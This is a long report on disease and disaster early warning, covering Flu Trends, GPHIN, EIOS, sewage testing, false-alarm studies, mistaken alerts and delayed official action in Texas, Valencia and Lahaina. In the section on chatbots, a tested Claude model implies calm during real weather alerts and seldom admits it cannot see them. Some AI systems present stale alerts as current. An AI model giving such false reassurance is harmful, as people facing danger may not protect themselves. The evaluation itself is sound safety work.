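Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to track flu faster than official counts did. US flu figures come from clinics and appear one to two weeks late, but people search for symptoms as soon as they feel ill. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with several years of official figures and kept the 45 that together matched them best. The model could then estimate flu levels with a delay of about a day.

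Because there were so many search terms and so few flu seasons, some terms matched by chance. Searches about high-school basketball rise and fall with flu because both peak in winter, and engineers had to remove such terms by hand. When a new flu strain spread in the spring of 2009, outside the normal season, the model badly underestimated its spread.

After Google revised the model, its estimates went from too low to too high. From August 2011 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at the peak of the 2012–13 winter they were about double the official figure. Alarming news coverage may have prompted healthy people to search for flu, and changes to Google's search engine, such as suggested search terms, altered what people typed. Critics calculated in 2014 that three-week-old official figures estimated current flu levels better than Flu Trends did.

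Google closed the public website in 2015 and passed the technology to groups such as HealthMap. Combining the search data with the delayed official counts gave better estimates than either source alone. The model's main weakness was that nobody corrected it often enough as people's searches changed.

### Canada's missing alerts

GPHIN's software kept working, but its warnings to the outside world almost stopped. A GPHIN alert is an email with a link to one article about a possible threat. Alerts went to about 450 subscribers in Canada and 520 abroad, while GPHIN's daily report went only to Canadians. *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, found that in 2018 the public health agency began requiring senior managers to approve each alert. Analysts had previously issued them on their own authority.

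GPHIN issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, and one in 2019. The auditors counted one more in 2020, and the independent review, which covered a longer period, counted two. None was about COVID-19, although the auditors noted that the agency's criteria called for an alert about any unusual event with the potential for serious impact or spread.

Officials told the auditors that the change was meant to ensure awareness of emerging issues and a proper response to them. The reviewers were instead told of a concern that foreign governments might take an alert as Canada's official position. The reviewers found no written record of who had ordered the changes or why, and some senior managers overseeing GPHIN could not say what alerts were for. In one case a director general stopped an alert without giving a reason. The Auditor General's testimony to Parliament, on openparliament.ca,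 suggests that the change left staff unsure when to issue an alert.

Whether the approval rule delayed the response to COVID-19 is less clear. Officials said that other sources had already spread the news by the end of December, so analysts never proposed an alert. The daily report reached Canadian officials on December 31, and the agency's leaders acted on a special report the next morning. The clearest loss was to foreign subscribers, who received nothing directly from GPHIN and had to rely on other systems.

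Canada's bigger failure came after detection. From January to mid-March 2020, the agency produced five rapid risk assessments, using a method that could not estimate the chance of a pandemic. The first four rated the impact as low. The last, on March 16, rated the risk to the public as high, by which time Canada had 401 confirmed cases. Bloodworth and her co-authors found that GPHIN was only weakly connected to the staff who assess risk.

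In September 2020 the agency introduced written rules for alerts. Analysts now discuss a signal with a senior epidemiologist and then give the director a brief spoken justification. A person still has to approve each alert, but the rules specify who does so and by what criteria.

### EIOS and language models

WHO's main tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which it developed with the European Commission and launched in 2017. About a fifth of its input comes from GPHIN. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use EIOS, according to *Public health round-up*. The EIOS team's newsletter reports that version 2.0 reached users at the end of September 2025, with more AI, new data sources and a multilingual interface.

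The best evidence on EIOS in daily use comes from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. For two weeks in July 2023, its staff screened 56 chosen sources in EIOS as usual, while an evaluator screened more than 1,000. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| | 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
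|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals caught on the day, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Relevant signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The longer list caught one more signal and was typically half a day faster, but it required screening about 31 times as many articles. At 30 seconds per article, the extra reading would occupy between three and four people full time. The 20 signals were those the institute's own team had reported, so the true hit rate could be lower.

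The evaluation also found that only 35 of the 56 sources were still active by December 2023, and that EIOS had marked just five of the other 21 as inactive. When a news feed stops unnoticed, users can mistake the lack of reports for a quiet day, as with the frozen alarm software in Ohio.

Large language models could reduce the reading. They can extract the place, date and number of cases from an article, judge whether it reports something new, and summarise it. BlueDot already uses AI to write routine reports, and clients can ask questions about its data in everyday language. The models' mistakes could be hard to spot because an inaccurate summary can read as smoothly as an accurate one. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* warns that systems combining official data with social media may be prone to misinformation and invented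 details. According to *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, researchers evaluate detectors of new diseases on past cases, so these tests have the same problem as BlueDot's.

The German and Korean evaluations used data from 2023, before the upgrade, so they cannot show how early EIOS detected the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 or whether its new AI tools helped.

### Testing sewage

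Wastewater monitoring does not depend on news reports or on people seeing a doctor. Infected people shed many viruses in their faeces, some before they feel ill and some without ever having symptoms. Staff at a treatment plant collect a sample, and a laboratory concentrates it and tests for the virus's genetic material. One sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people.

How much earlier a more sensitive test detects an outbreak depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose a laboratory can detect a virus in sewage once 100 people in a city are shedding it, and infections double every three days. A test twice as sensitive would detect it at 50 people, only three days earlier. If the sewage plant sends samples twice a week and results take four days, faster processing may save as much time as a more sensitive test.

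Recent results from sewage testing are promising. In January 2025, researchers in Houston found measles virus in sewage sampled 10 days before the authorities reported two cases in the same area. They published the finding only after the cases were known, so nobody used it as a warning, but it shows that the method can detect measles early. In autumn 2025, German laboratories found wild poliovirus in Hamburg's sewage, although doctors had reported no cases in the city.

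Sewage testing cannot show who is infected, and a single positive sample may come from a traveller who has already left. Standard tests find only the viruses they are designed for. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unknown virus, but it costs more and easily misses rare ones.

### From signal to action

When sewage tests positive for polio, the response is obvious. After repeated findings in London in 2022, health authorities offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine. For an unexplained illness, officials first have to establish what it is and whether it spreads between people. BlueDot warned its clients of possible Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in Equatorial Guinea in February 2023, but blood tests had to confirm the outbreak.

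Checking takes time even in a well-run office such as the Robert Koch Institute, where signals took a median of two calendar days, or one working day, to go from appearing to being included in a report. Of 223 signals reported over about six months, only 27 reached the weekly call with Germany's state health authorities. Evaluators asked six of the institute's officers whether signals from EIOS led to public health action. Two agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral, and the officers disagreed about whether passing on the information counted as action.

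The cost–loss rule explains some of this caution. Suppose an unexplained cluster has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an epidemic, and early action would avoid a loss of $1 billion. The expected saving is $1 million, which justifies a $20,000 investigation but not a $100 million halt to flights. Officials should therefore investigate on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before taking costly measures, but they may instead wait for strong evidence before doing either.

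International rules require governments to assess an unusual event within 48 hours and to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. But the country that reports bears much of the loss, while its neighbours get much of the benefit. After India reported plague in Surat in 1994, some countries stopped flights and refused Indian goods. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. News scanning makes an outbreak harder to hide, but it also gives a government that fears such losses a reason to suppress news of it.

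WHO faced similar pressures over COVID-19. In a notice on January 5, 2020, it advised against travel or trade restrictions on China. Its emergency committee met on January 22, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until January 30. The independent panel that later reviewed the response judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the January 22 meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. By the time Wuhan stopped outbound flights in late January, an estimated 5 million people had left the city.

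## Do false alarms and AI-written messages make people ignore warnings?

Forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Roulston and Smith built that assumption into their model of alert thresholds. Researchers have since tested it mainly on tornado warnings in the United States, where about three in four are false alarms.

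### Tornado warnings and casualties

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio in each area. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer lead times. But casualty figures don't show whether the victims ignored a warning, never received one or had nowhere safe to go.

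Many forecasters accepted the finding. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of tornado warnings were false around the time of the deadly 2011 season. The meteorologist James Spann said there was "no doubt in my mind" that the false alarms had killed people (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Christian Science Monitor, 2017). Since 2012 the National Weather Service has tried harder to avoid false alarms. A smaller share of warnings are now false, but forecasters also catch a smaller share of tornadoes and give less lead time.

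For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event. People in counties with a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher had 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Having no family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in the odds of taking action as a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio.

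The authors rightly urged caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Everyone in a county also had the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews covered at most 17 different ratios, and any other difference between those counties could have influenced the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that frequent false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings. It used four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. People who thought alerts were accurate were more likely to have acted, but so were people who thought false alarms were common. This may be because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

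Respondents estimated the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the average in their counties was about 87%. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. These answers are predictions, and people may act differently when a siren sounds.

### Experiments on compliance

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. In experiments reviewed by Lim and colleagues, people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how often they thought the alarms were right. This is a poor strategy when protection costs much less than the loss it prevents. Suppose 25 of 100 tornado warnings are real. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the warnings will take shelter in only about 6 of the 25 real events, while someone who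 always responds will take shelter in all 25. If sheltering costs 2% of the loss it avoids, the cost–loss rule favours responding every time.

In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published experiments in which volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. The volunteers received advice from a computer whose rate of false alarms varied. Frequent false alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but a modest cut in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and the quality of decisions. The volunteers faced many similar nights in quick succession, though, whereas a household may go years between tornado warnings.

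### Why the studies disagree

The researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor's team recorded recent behaviour, and Lim's team asked people to recall a past tornado, sometimes long afterwards. The false alarm ratio is also a rough measure. The counties in Lim's surveys averaged only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one confirmed tornado could change a county's ratio by several points. Thirty percent of respondents lived in counties with a ratio of 100%.

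Residents and the Weather Service also define false alarms differently. The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described an event that didn't happen as predicted, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and 7% mentioned a test or a faulty siren. A family that sees a violent storm pass a few miles away may think the warning was right even though the Weather Service counts it as a false alarm.

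Which threshold is better depends on this disagreement. In the invented town, the false alarm ratio is 59% at the strict setting and 91% at the middle one. Suppose half the residents respond at the strict setting, which would save 1,665 units. If the effect that Trainor's team found applied there, only about 34% would respond at the middle setting, saving about 1,250 units. If false alarms had no effect, as in Lim's surveys, half would still respond at the middle setting, saving 1,828 units.

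The evidence supports a cry-wolf effect in some places, but not a general collapse of trust. Survey research that Lim and colleagues cite found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service. Among Android users who got an earthquake alert and felt nothing, 79% still found it very helpful.

People may find repeated false alarms from one siren harder to forgive. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren has gone off by mistake several times. A resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would probably panic but then wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

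### Hawaii's missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. The alert was false, and the state's emergency management agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

Investigators from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) traced the alert to an unannounced drill at a change of shift. A supervisor played a recording that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal declined to speak to the investigators, but had told the state agency in writing that the threat seemed real. Colleagues in the room understood that it was a drill.

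The software contributed to the mistake because it listed test messages and live alerts in the same menu and used the same confirmation prompt for both. One person could also send a live alert to the whole state without anyone else's approval. The correction took so long mainly because the agency had never prepared one. Within minutes, staff stopped the alert from going to more phones, but then had to decide which kind of message they could use and write it from scratch. The agency later prepared a cancellation message and required two people to send an alert.

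Many people believed the alert. Some hid in bathrooms and garages, and others phoned their families to say goodbye. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention read tweets from the period and found that, after the correction, people complained that they had not known what to do and expressed distrust of the authorities.

Good measurements of how Hawaiians responded to alerts after the false missile alert are hard to find. During the Pacific tsunami warning of July 2025, traffic jammed Honolulu's roads as people left the coast. This suggests that the false alert had not destroyed their willingness to act on warnings, though a tsunami is a more familiar danger than a missile.

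### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

On the afternoon of January 9, 2025, with wildfires burning around Los Angeles, the county tried to warn people near the new Kenneth Fire to prepare to evacuate, but the message went to phones across the whole county, home to nearly 10 million people. Officials sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving stray alerts into the next day. The county's emergency management director begged residents not to turn alerts off.

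Robert Garcia, a local member of Congress, published a report on the error in May 2025. It found that county staff had correctly marked the area to warn, but that the software, made by Genasys, had not sent that area to the federal system that distributes alerts, probably because of a network fault. As a result, the alert went to the entire county. The software did not notify staff that the area was missing.

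Staff could not easily have seen this error before sending, so a second person's approval might not have stopped it. A better safeguard would be for the software to show staff the area the federal system has received and have them confirm it. Staff would need a way to override the check, so that a network fault could not block a real warning.

The wording made the mistake worse. The message said there was an evacuation warning "in your area" but named neither the fire nor a place, so someone 30 miles away could not tell that it was meant for other people.

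### What a good message contains

According to Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings*, the Warning Lexicon, a guide for people who write alerts, lists what a message should include: its source, the hazard, the place and people at risk, the time, and what to do. A version of the Los Angeles alert that does most of this might read: "LA County Fire Department: The Kenneth Fire is burning near Calabasas and West Hills. If you are in either place, pack now and be ready to leave tonight. If you are elsewhere, you do not need to act." At about 200 characters, it would fit on newer US phones, which accept alerts of up to 360 characters, but not on older ones, which accept only 90, so officials often have to write two versions.

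In experiments for the US Department of Homeland Security, published in 2014, people who read longer, more complete messages understood them better and were more ready to act than people who read 90-character ones. Short messages can also delay evacuation, because people with too little information look for more before they leave.

Warnings that describe the likely damage help less than many forecasters hope. In a 2018 New Zealand experiment, Sally Potter and colleagues gave some people a storm warning that described the likely effects and others a warning that gave wind speeds. People who read about the effects found the storm more threatening, but did not differ significantly from the others in what they intended to do. The experiment measured intentions after an imaginary warning, which are easier to measure than what people do after a real one.

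Official terms can also mislead people. Before the mudslides in Montecito, California, in January 2018, officials ordered some areas to evacuate and described evacuation in others as voluntary. Many residents in the voluntary zone stayed, and some of the 23 people who died were in that zone. California has since replaced "mandatory" and "voluntary" with "evacuation order" and "evacuation warning".

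### Alerts written by AI

Generative AI could help officials who write jargon or leave out information they assume people know. It can draft two lengths of a message within seconds and check a draft for a missing place or time. Most emergency management agencies in the United States don't let staff use it, but experts believe many already do, according to Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

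In October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind. The manager had made it with a chatbot to focus attention on the risk in that county. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, heard about it from a meteorologist and told Bittle that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but that the result was not meteorologically accurate. Having a person approve a chatbot's forecast graphic is a weak check if that person can't judge the forecast.

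The National Weather Service has made a similar mistake. In January 2026 a local office posted a wind forecast with an AI-made base map that included invented Idaho towns called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen's *Whata Bod* reports that the office deleted the post on the day the Washington Post asked about it. The forecast was for mild winds, so the map probably did little harm. But during a 2017 flood in California, an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation, according to a government study cited in Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*.

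Early evidence suggests that people don't automatically distrust AI-written messages. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran AI-written and human-written Facebook ads about emergency preparedness. *AI to the rescue?* (2025), the university's own account in Texas Connect, reports that viewers often found the AI-written ads more credible. Those ads also caused more concern, while the human-written ads made people feel safer. Concern may prompt people to prepare, but the team measured clicks, comments and likes rather than preparation, and the article gives no sample sizes.

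Labeling messages as AI-written may not change people's responses much either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI had written the text. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, whatever the label, according to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*. This is only indirect evidence about disaster alerts, because the readers had time to think and faced no danger. The result also suggests that a label would not protect people from a message that was wrong.

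AI can also make false warnings look real. Beaty (2025) reports in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* that when tsunami alerts went out around the Pacific in July 2025, AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, and many got millions of views before fact-checkers could respond.

Translation is one of the most useful uses of AI, because few forecasters can write a warning in five languages. The National Weather Service has used AI to translate forecasts and warnings since 2023, but stopped for most of April 2025 when its contract with the supplier lapsed. The Texas researchers, who worked with Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean speakers, found that the software had trouble with regional variations and with words that have no English equivalent. An official who doesn't speak the language can't catch such errors, so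 agencies need native speakers to approve standard phrases in advance.

### Asking a chatbot whether a warning is in force

Some people now ask a chatbot about the weather instead of waiting for an alert. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested how one Claude model answered such questions in 69 cases with an active official US weather alert and 32 without one. The model answered each case with and without access to the alerts.

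| What the model had | Implied calm during a real alert | Raised some alarm when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and detailed instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and basic instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, but an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |

Without access to the alerts, the model never said that no warning existed, but it often described conditions as calm. Telling it to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not help, and it admitted this in only 12 of 69 answers. Giving it the alerts ended the false reassurance. With the basic instructions, most of the needless alarms remained, though nearly all of them were then minor. Adding one sentence to those instructions about what to do when there was no alert cut the needless alarms from 28 to 10.

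Fadurudeen built the system and labelled the answers alone, using categories written after seeing some of the results. The test included no tornado or hurricane warnings, where a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

Hezron Ochiel collected 36 answers from AI systems to questions about floods in Kenya, Mozambique, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania (Mail & Guardian, 2026). Most answers gave sensible first advice, such as moving children away from rising water, but the systems did worse when asked whether a local warning was in force. Some presented seasonal forecasts or old alerts in ways that people could mistake for a current warning. The best told people they couldn't confirm a warning and directed them to the official source. The sample was too small to rank the systems.

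### Warned but unable to act

Some people who ignore a warning believe it but have no way to act on it. In 2023, 30% of people in the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll who had lived through a disaster in the previous five years said they had received no warning, according to PreventionWeb's *Nearly half the global population feels unable to protect themselves from disasters*, and by 2025 that share had fallen to 20%. In Central and Western Africa, it fell from 62% to 53%.

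Jessop and colleagues report that in the 2025 poll, three-quarters of people who were warned in upper-middle-income countries said they could act on the warning, compared with fewer than half in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The poll relies on people's own accounts and can't include anyone who died.

In Central and Western Africa, 47 of every 100 people in a disaster get a warning. As a rough illustration, if 80% of them believed it and 45% of those who believed it could act, about 17 of the 100 would protect themselves.

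| Change | People who protect themselves, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Everyone warned believes the warning | 21 |
| 75% of believers can act | 28 |
| 95% of people get a warning, as in East Asia | 34 |

The 80% figure is a guess. Removing disbelief would help as much as extending the warnings only if disbelief affected at least about half of the people warned.

People who can't act on a warning often lack the money to do so. A family without a car may be unable to leave a flood plain, and a labourer may lose a day's pay by leaving. Raquel Izarra, the volunteer who measures rain in Lima, told Jessop and colleagues that in poorer areas even the monthly phone bill can be hard to pay. US officials advise people in mobile homes to find other shelter when a tornado approaches, which doesn't help much if there is none nearby.

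Surveys can make a lack of safe shelter look like disbelief. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a tornado warning, 1,341 said they did not believe the storm was a threat, and 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. The survey's list of five reasons did not include having nowhere safe to go.

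## What happens when officials delay or do not act on a warning?

When forecasters detect a danger in time, an official often still has to pass the warning on, order an evacuation or sound a siren. In Texas in 2025, Spain in 2024 and Hawaii in 2023, officials took that step late or not at all. Investigators have reconstructed much of the timing, so it is possible to judge what an earlier decision could have changed.

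### Kerr County, Texas

On July 4, 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, and two more were still missing a year later. Between 7 and 12 inches (18 to 30 cm) of rain had fallen on the river's headwaters, most of it within three hours, according to KSAT's *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) lists every federal flood warning for the county that night. The table combines the review's warning times with county officials' testimony to legislators, which The Texas Tribune (2025) reported, and with emergency call records that the Tribune later obtained.

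| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The Weather Service sends its first flash flood warning for Hunt to phones |
| 2:52 | An innkeeper on the river makes the first emergency call |
| About 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:35 | The Weather Service extends the warning and alerts phones again |
| 3:39 to 3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office; nobody answers |
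| 4:03 | The Weather Service declares a flash flood emergency, a rare step |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks for a local alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it |
| About 5:03 | The alert goes out, by the sheriff's account |
| 5:10 | The Hunt gauge gives its last reading, 37.5 feet (11.4 m) |
| 5:34 | The Weather Service first alerts phones in Kerrville, downstream |
| About 6:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |

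The Weather Service calculates that its first warning gave Hunt 106 minutes of lead time, against a goal of 65. But it starts counting when it issues the warning, even for people who slept through the alert. Kerrville, about 9.5 miles (15 km) downstream, got 26 minutes. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville at 3:33, but that type of warning does not go to phones. If the warning had gone to phones, the town would have had almost two and a half hours.

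NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, objected that the 65-minute goal applies to averages, and that the local office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The inspector general replied that an average would hide the differences between places. The inspector general's argument is the better one for judging warnings, because extra minutes in another town did not help people in Kerrville.

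The people in charge of the county's response were asleep. County Judge Rob Kelly, the elected head of the county government, was at a lake house outside the county. The emergency coordinator, William Thomas, was ill at home and woke at about 5:30. The sheriff, Larry Leitha, had gone to bed unconcerned about the weather, and a deputy contacted him at 4:20. The county's emergency plan named the fire marshal as next in line for Thomas's job, but nobody was standing in for him. The plan also called for "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning, which could include warning the public and evacuating low ground. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that county officials had effectively disregarded the state's alerts before the storm.

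### The 4:22 request

The firefighter wanted the county to tell people in Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. The county had a system for this, CodeRED, which sends recorded calls and texts. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor would have to approve the message, according to CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*.

The sheriff's testimony suggests that the approval did not cause the delay, despite how it looks in that exchange. The sergeant approved the alert within a minute, but it then went unsent for about 40 minutes while two dispatchers answered calls from people in the water. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) quotes a legislator who described the dispatchers as overwhelmed.

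The delay may have been longer. CBS News reports that the alert had still not gone out at 5:11. *Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert* (Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero, 2025) reports that the first message came about 90 minutes after the request and that some messages came after 10 a.m. Some people in Hunt received their first alert of any kind at 5:34, after the peak, according to KSAT's *Kerr County leaders not ready to answer questions on delayed CodeRED Alert* (2025).

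Sending the alert at 4:23 would probably have saved few people in Hunt, where one family was already on a roof at 3:30. It could have helped people downstream, but the firefighter had asked for an alert only to Hunt. A county-wide alert at 2:52, when the innkeeper called, would have been much more useful, giving Kerrville about three hours' warning. To send it, the county would have needed someone awake and willing to act on one phone call and a Weather Service warning.

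### Camp Mystic

Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp about 5 miles (8 km) upstream of Hunt, lost 25 campers, two counsellors and its co-executive director, Dick Eastland. The state committees examined the camp's conduct separately from the county's and found that the warnings had reached the camp.

A flood watch, which means that flooding is possible, covered the camp from the afternoon of July 3. None of the permanent staff the investigators interviewed remembered knowing about it. The 1:14 warning reached several phones at the camp, and the night watchman knew of it by 1:20. Eastland was awake, checking radar images and his own rain gauge. At 1:45 he woke his son Edward to help move boats and equipment.

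At about 2:30, two teenage counsellors ran through the storm to the office because water was coming into their cabins. The Eastlands decided the water was running off the hill behind the cabins and told the counsellors to soak it up with towels. Just before 3:00, the gate guard radioed that water was coming through her house, and Dick Eastland began an evacuation.

By then an hour and three-quarters had passed since the warning. The committees concluded that every camper could have walked to higher ground in that time, and still could have at 3:00, when about an inch of water covered the road. Instead, three men drove the girls out a few cabins at a time, and nobody used the loudspeakers that played "Taps" each night. By the third trip, the water was too high for the remaining girls to walk through. Not counting the cabin counsellors, at least 39 other adults were on the same side of the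 creek, and the camp gave dozens of them no part in the evacuation.

State rules required a written plan for evacuating every occupied building. Under the camp's one-page instructions, girls were to stay in their cabins and wait during a flood, on the grounds that all the cabins stood on "high, safe locations". For a fire, the same page listed where to go and which counsellor should walk at the front. Cabin counsellors had no phones or radios, so they could not call anyone to question the flood instructions. Some took their girls out anyway, while others waited as instructed.

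On July 2, two days before the flood, a state inspector recorded that the camp's emergency plan met the requirements. The state's inspectors were trained in sanitation, and they checked that a plan existed but did not approve its contents. The official scoring of the Brumadinho dam had the same flaw. It gave credit for having instruments whether or not they could detect the likely failure.

Texas now requires camps to submit their plans for approval each year and bars most cabins from floodplains. Legislators said their 2025 laws had dealt with every deficiency the report identified except the counsellors' inability to contact the camp's owners, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The committees did not try to settle legal responsibility, which is the subject of the families' lawsuits.

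Earlier action would very likely have saved lives, because people at the camp had the warning, the time and a safe place within walking distance. Acting on every warning would also have caused little disruption. From October 2007 to July 1, 2025, the Weather Service issued only two flash flood warnings affecting the camp in June, July or August, so a rule that everyone walks uphill at each warning would have woken the girls about twice in 17 years. The rule would have had to name a place that was high enough, though. Girls whom the men took to the recreation hall survived by climbing to an indoor balcony inches above the water's highest point.

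### Valencia, October 2024

On October 29, 2024, floods around Valencia in eastern Spain killed 233 people, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026). The regional government could reach every phone in an area through ES-Alert, Spain's cell broadcast system, but did not send a message until 8:11 p.m., after the Poyo ravine had overflowed. Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* reports that callers had been asking the emergency line for help since 5:10 p.m. and that people had died in Chiva, Paiporta and Catarroja hours before the message.

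Jorge Suárez, a senior emergency official, told the investigating judge that he had proposed an alert between 5:10 and 5:15 and again at 5:38, according to Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch*. Suárez said a message was ready at 6:38, but the regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas, and other officials held it back because they wanted to tell the mayors first and Pradas doubted that she could legally confine people to their homes. Ara adds that Pradas asked to soften the wording on travel from a request to suspend it to "please avoid". A technician testified that Pradas had ordered staff to send nothing without her authorisation.

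These are witnesses' accounts, and no court has yet decided whether anyone committed a crime. Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra is investigating Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she wrote of "clear indications" that the two could have prevented deaths in La Torre, on the southern edge of Valencia city. El Periódico's *La estrategia de Mazón* (2026) reports that the region's high court declined in March 2026 to investigate Carlos Mazón, who was regional president when the disaster happened. The court reasoned that Mazón's absence that day would not be a crime, because the law did not make the president responsible for protecting people in the emergency.

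The court dispute is partly about whether an earlier alert would have saved anyone. Mazón's lawyer examined 42 deaths and argued that the 8:11 message would not have prevented most of them, because it did not tell people to go upstairs. Ruiz Tobarra replied that this amounted to calling the message useless, which strengthened the case against Pradas, who had authorised it. Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026) reports the exchange.

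The lawyer's argument concerns the message that officials sent and has little bearing on a better one sent earlier. An alert at 6:38 would have gone out 93 minutes earlier, and one sent when Suárez first proposed it would have gone out almost three hours earlier. But that alert was for towns threatened by the possible failure of the Forata dam, and Ara reports that it would not have covered the towns along the Poyo ravine. An early draft also ordered people to stay indoors. Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*, reports that Ruiz Tobarra considers that instruction wrong for people on ground floors and in garages.

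Sending the draft on time might therefore have done little to help many of the people who died. An alert to the towns along the ravine, telling people to go upstairs and leave their cars, would very probably have saved many of them. It would have mattered most where no rain was falling, because people there had little other sign of danger.

### Lahaina, August 2023

On August 8, 2023, a wildfire destroyed most of Lahaina, a town on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed 102 people. Strong winds had been bringing down power lines since the morning. Firefighters thought they had put out an early fire, but flames broke out again at about 2:50 p.m. The county sent an evacuation alert to phones at about 4:15 p.m. By then, power cuts and network damage had left many people without a phone signal.

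Maui also had about 80 outdoor sirens, and nobody sounded them. The head of the county's emergency agency, Herman Andaya, was on another island at a training event. A week later, he defended not using the sirens, saying that people in Hawaii associate them with tsunamis and might have gone uphill, into the fire. He resigned the next day, citing health reasons. The state's guidance listed wildfires among the dangers that officials could use the sirens for.

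The fear had some basis, since people cannot tell from a siren what is wrong. They were usually advised to check the radio or television when they heard one, and much of Lahaina had no electricity. But people who went outside would have seen smoke blowing down from the hills, and few would have walked towards it. The sirens were also one of the few ways left to reach people whose phones had no signal.

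A siren at 3:00 p.m. would have sounded more than an hour before the phone alert, when more roads were passable, and some people would probably have left in time. Others might not have heard it indoors with the windows shut against the wind, and fallen poles and traffic jams trapped some who did try to leave. Nobody can reliably estimate how many lives it would have saved. An investigation for Hawaii's attorney general found that officials had made little preparation despite days of warnings about dangerous fire weather, so even with an early siren, the evacuation would have been unplanned.

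### Why officials hesitate

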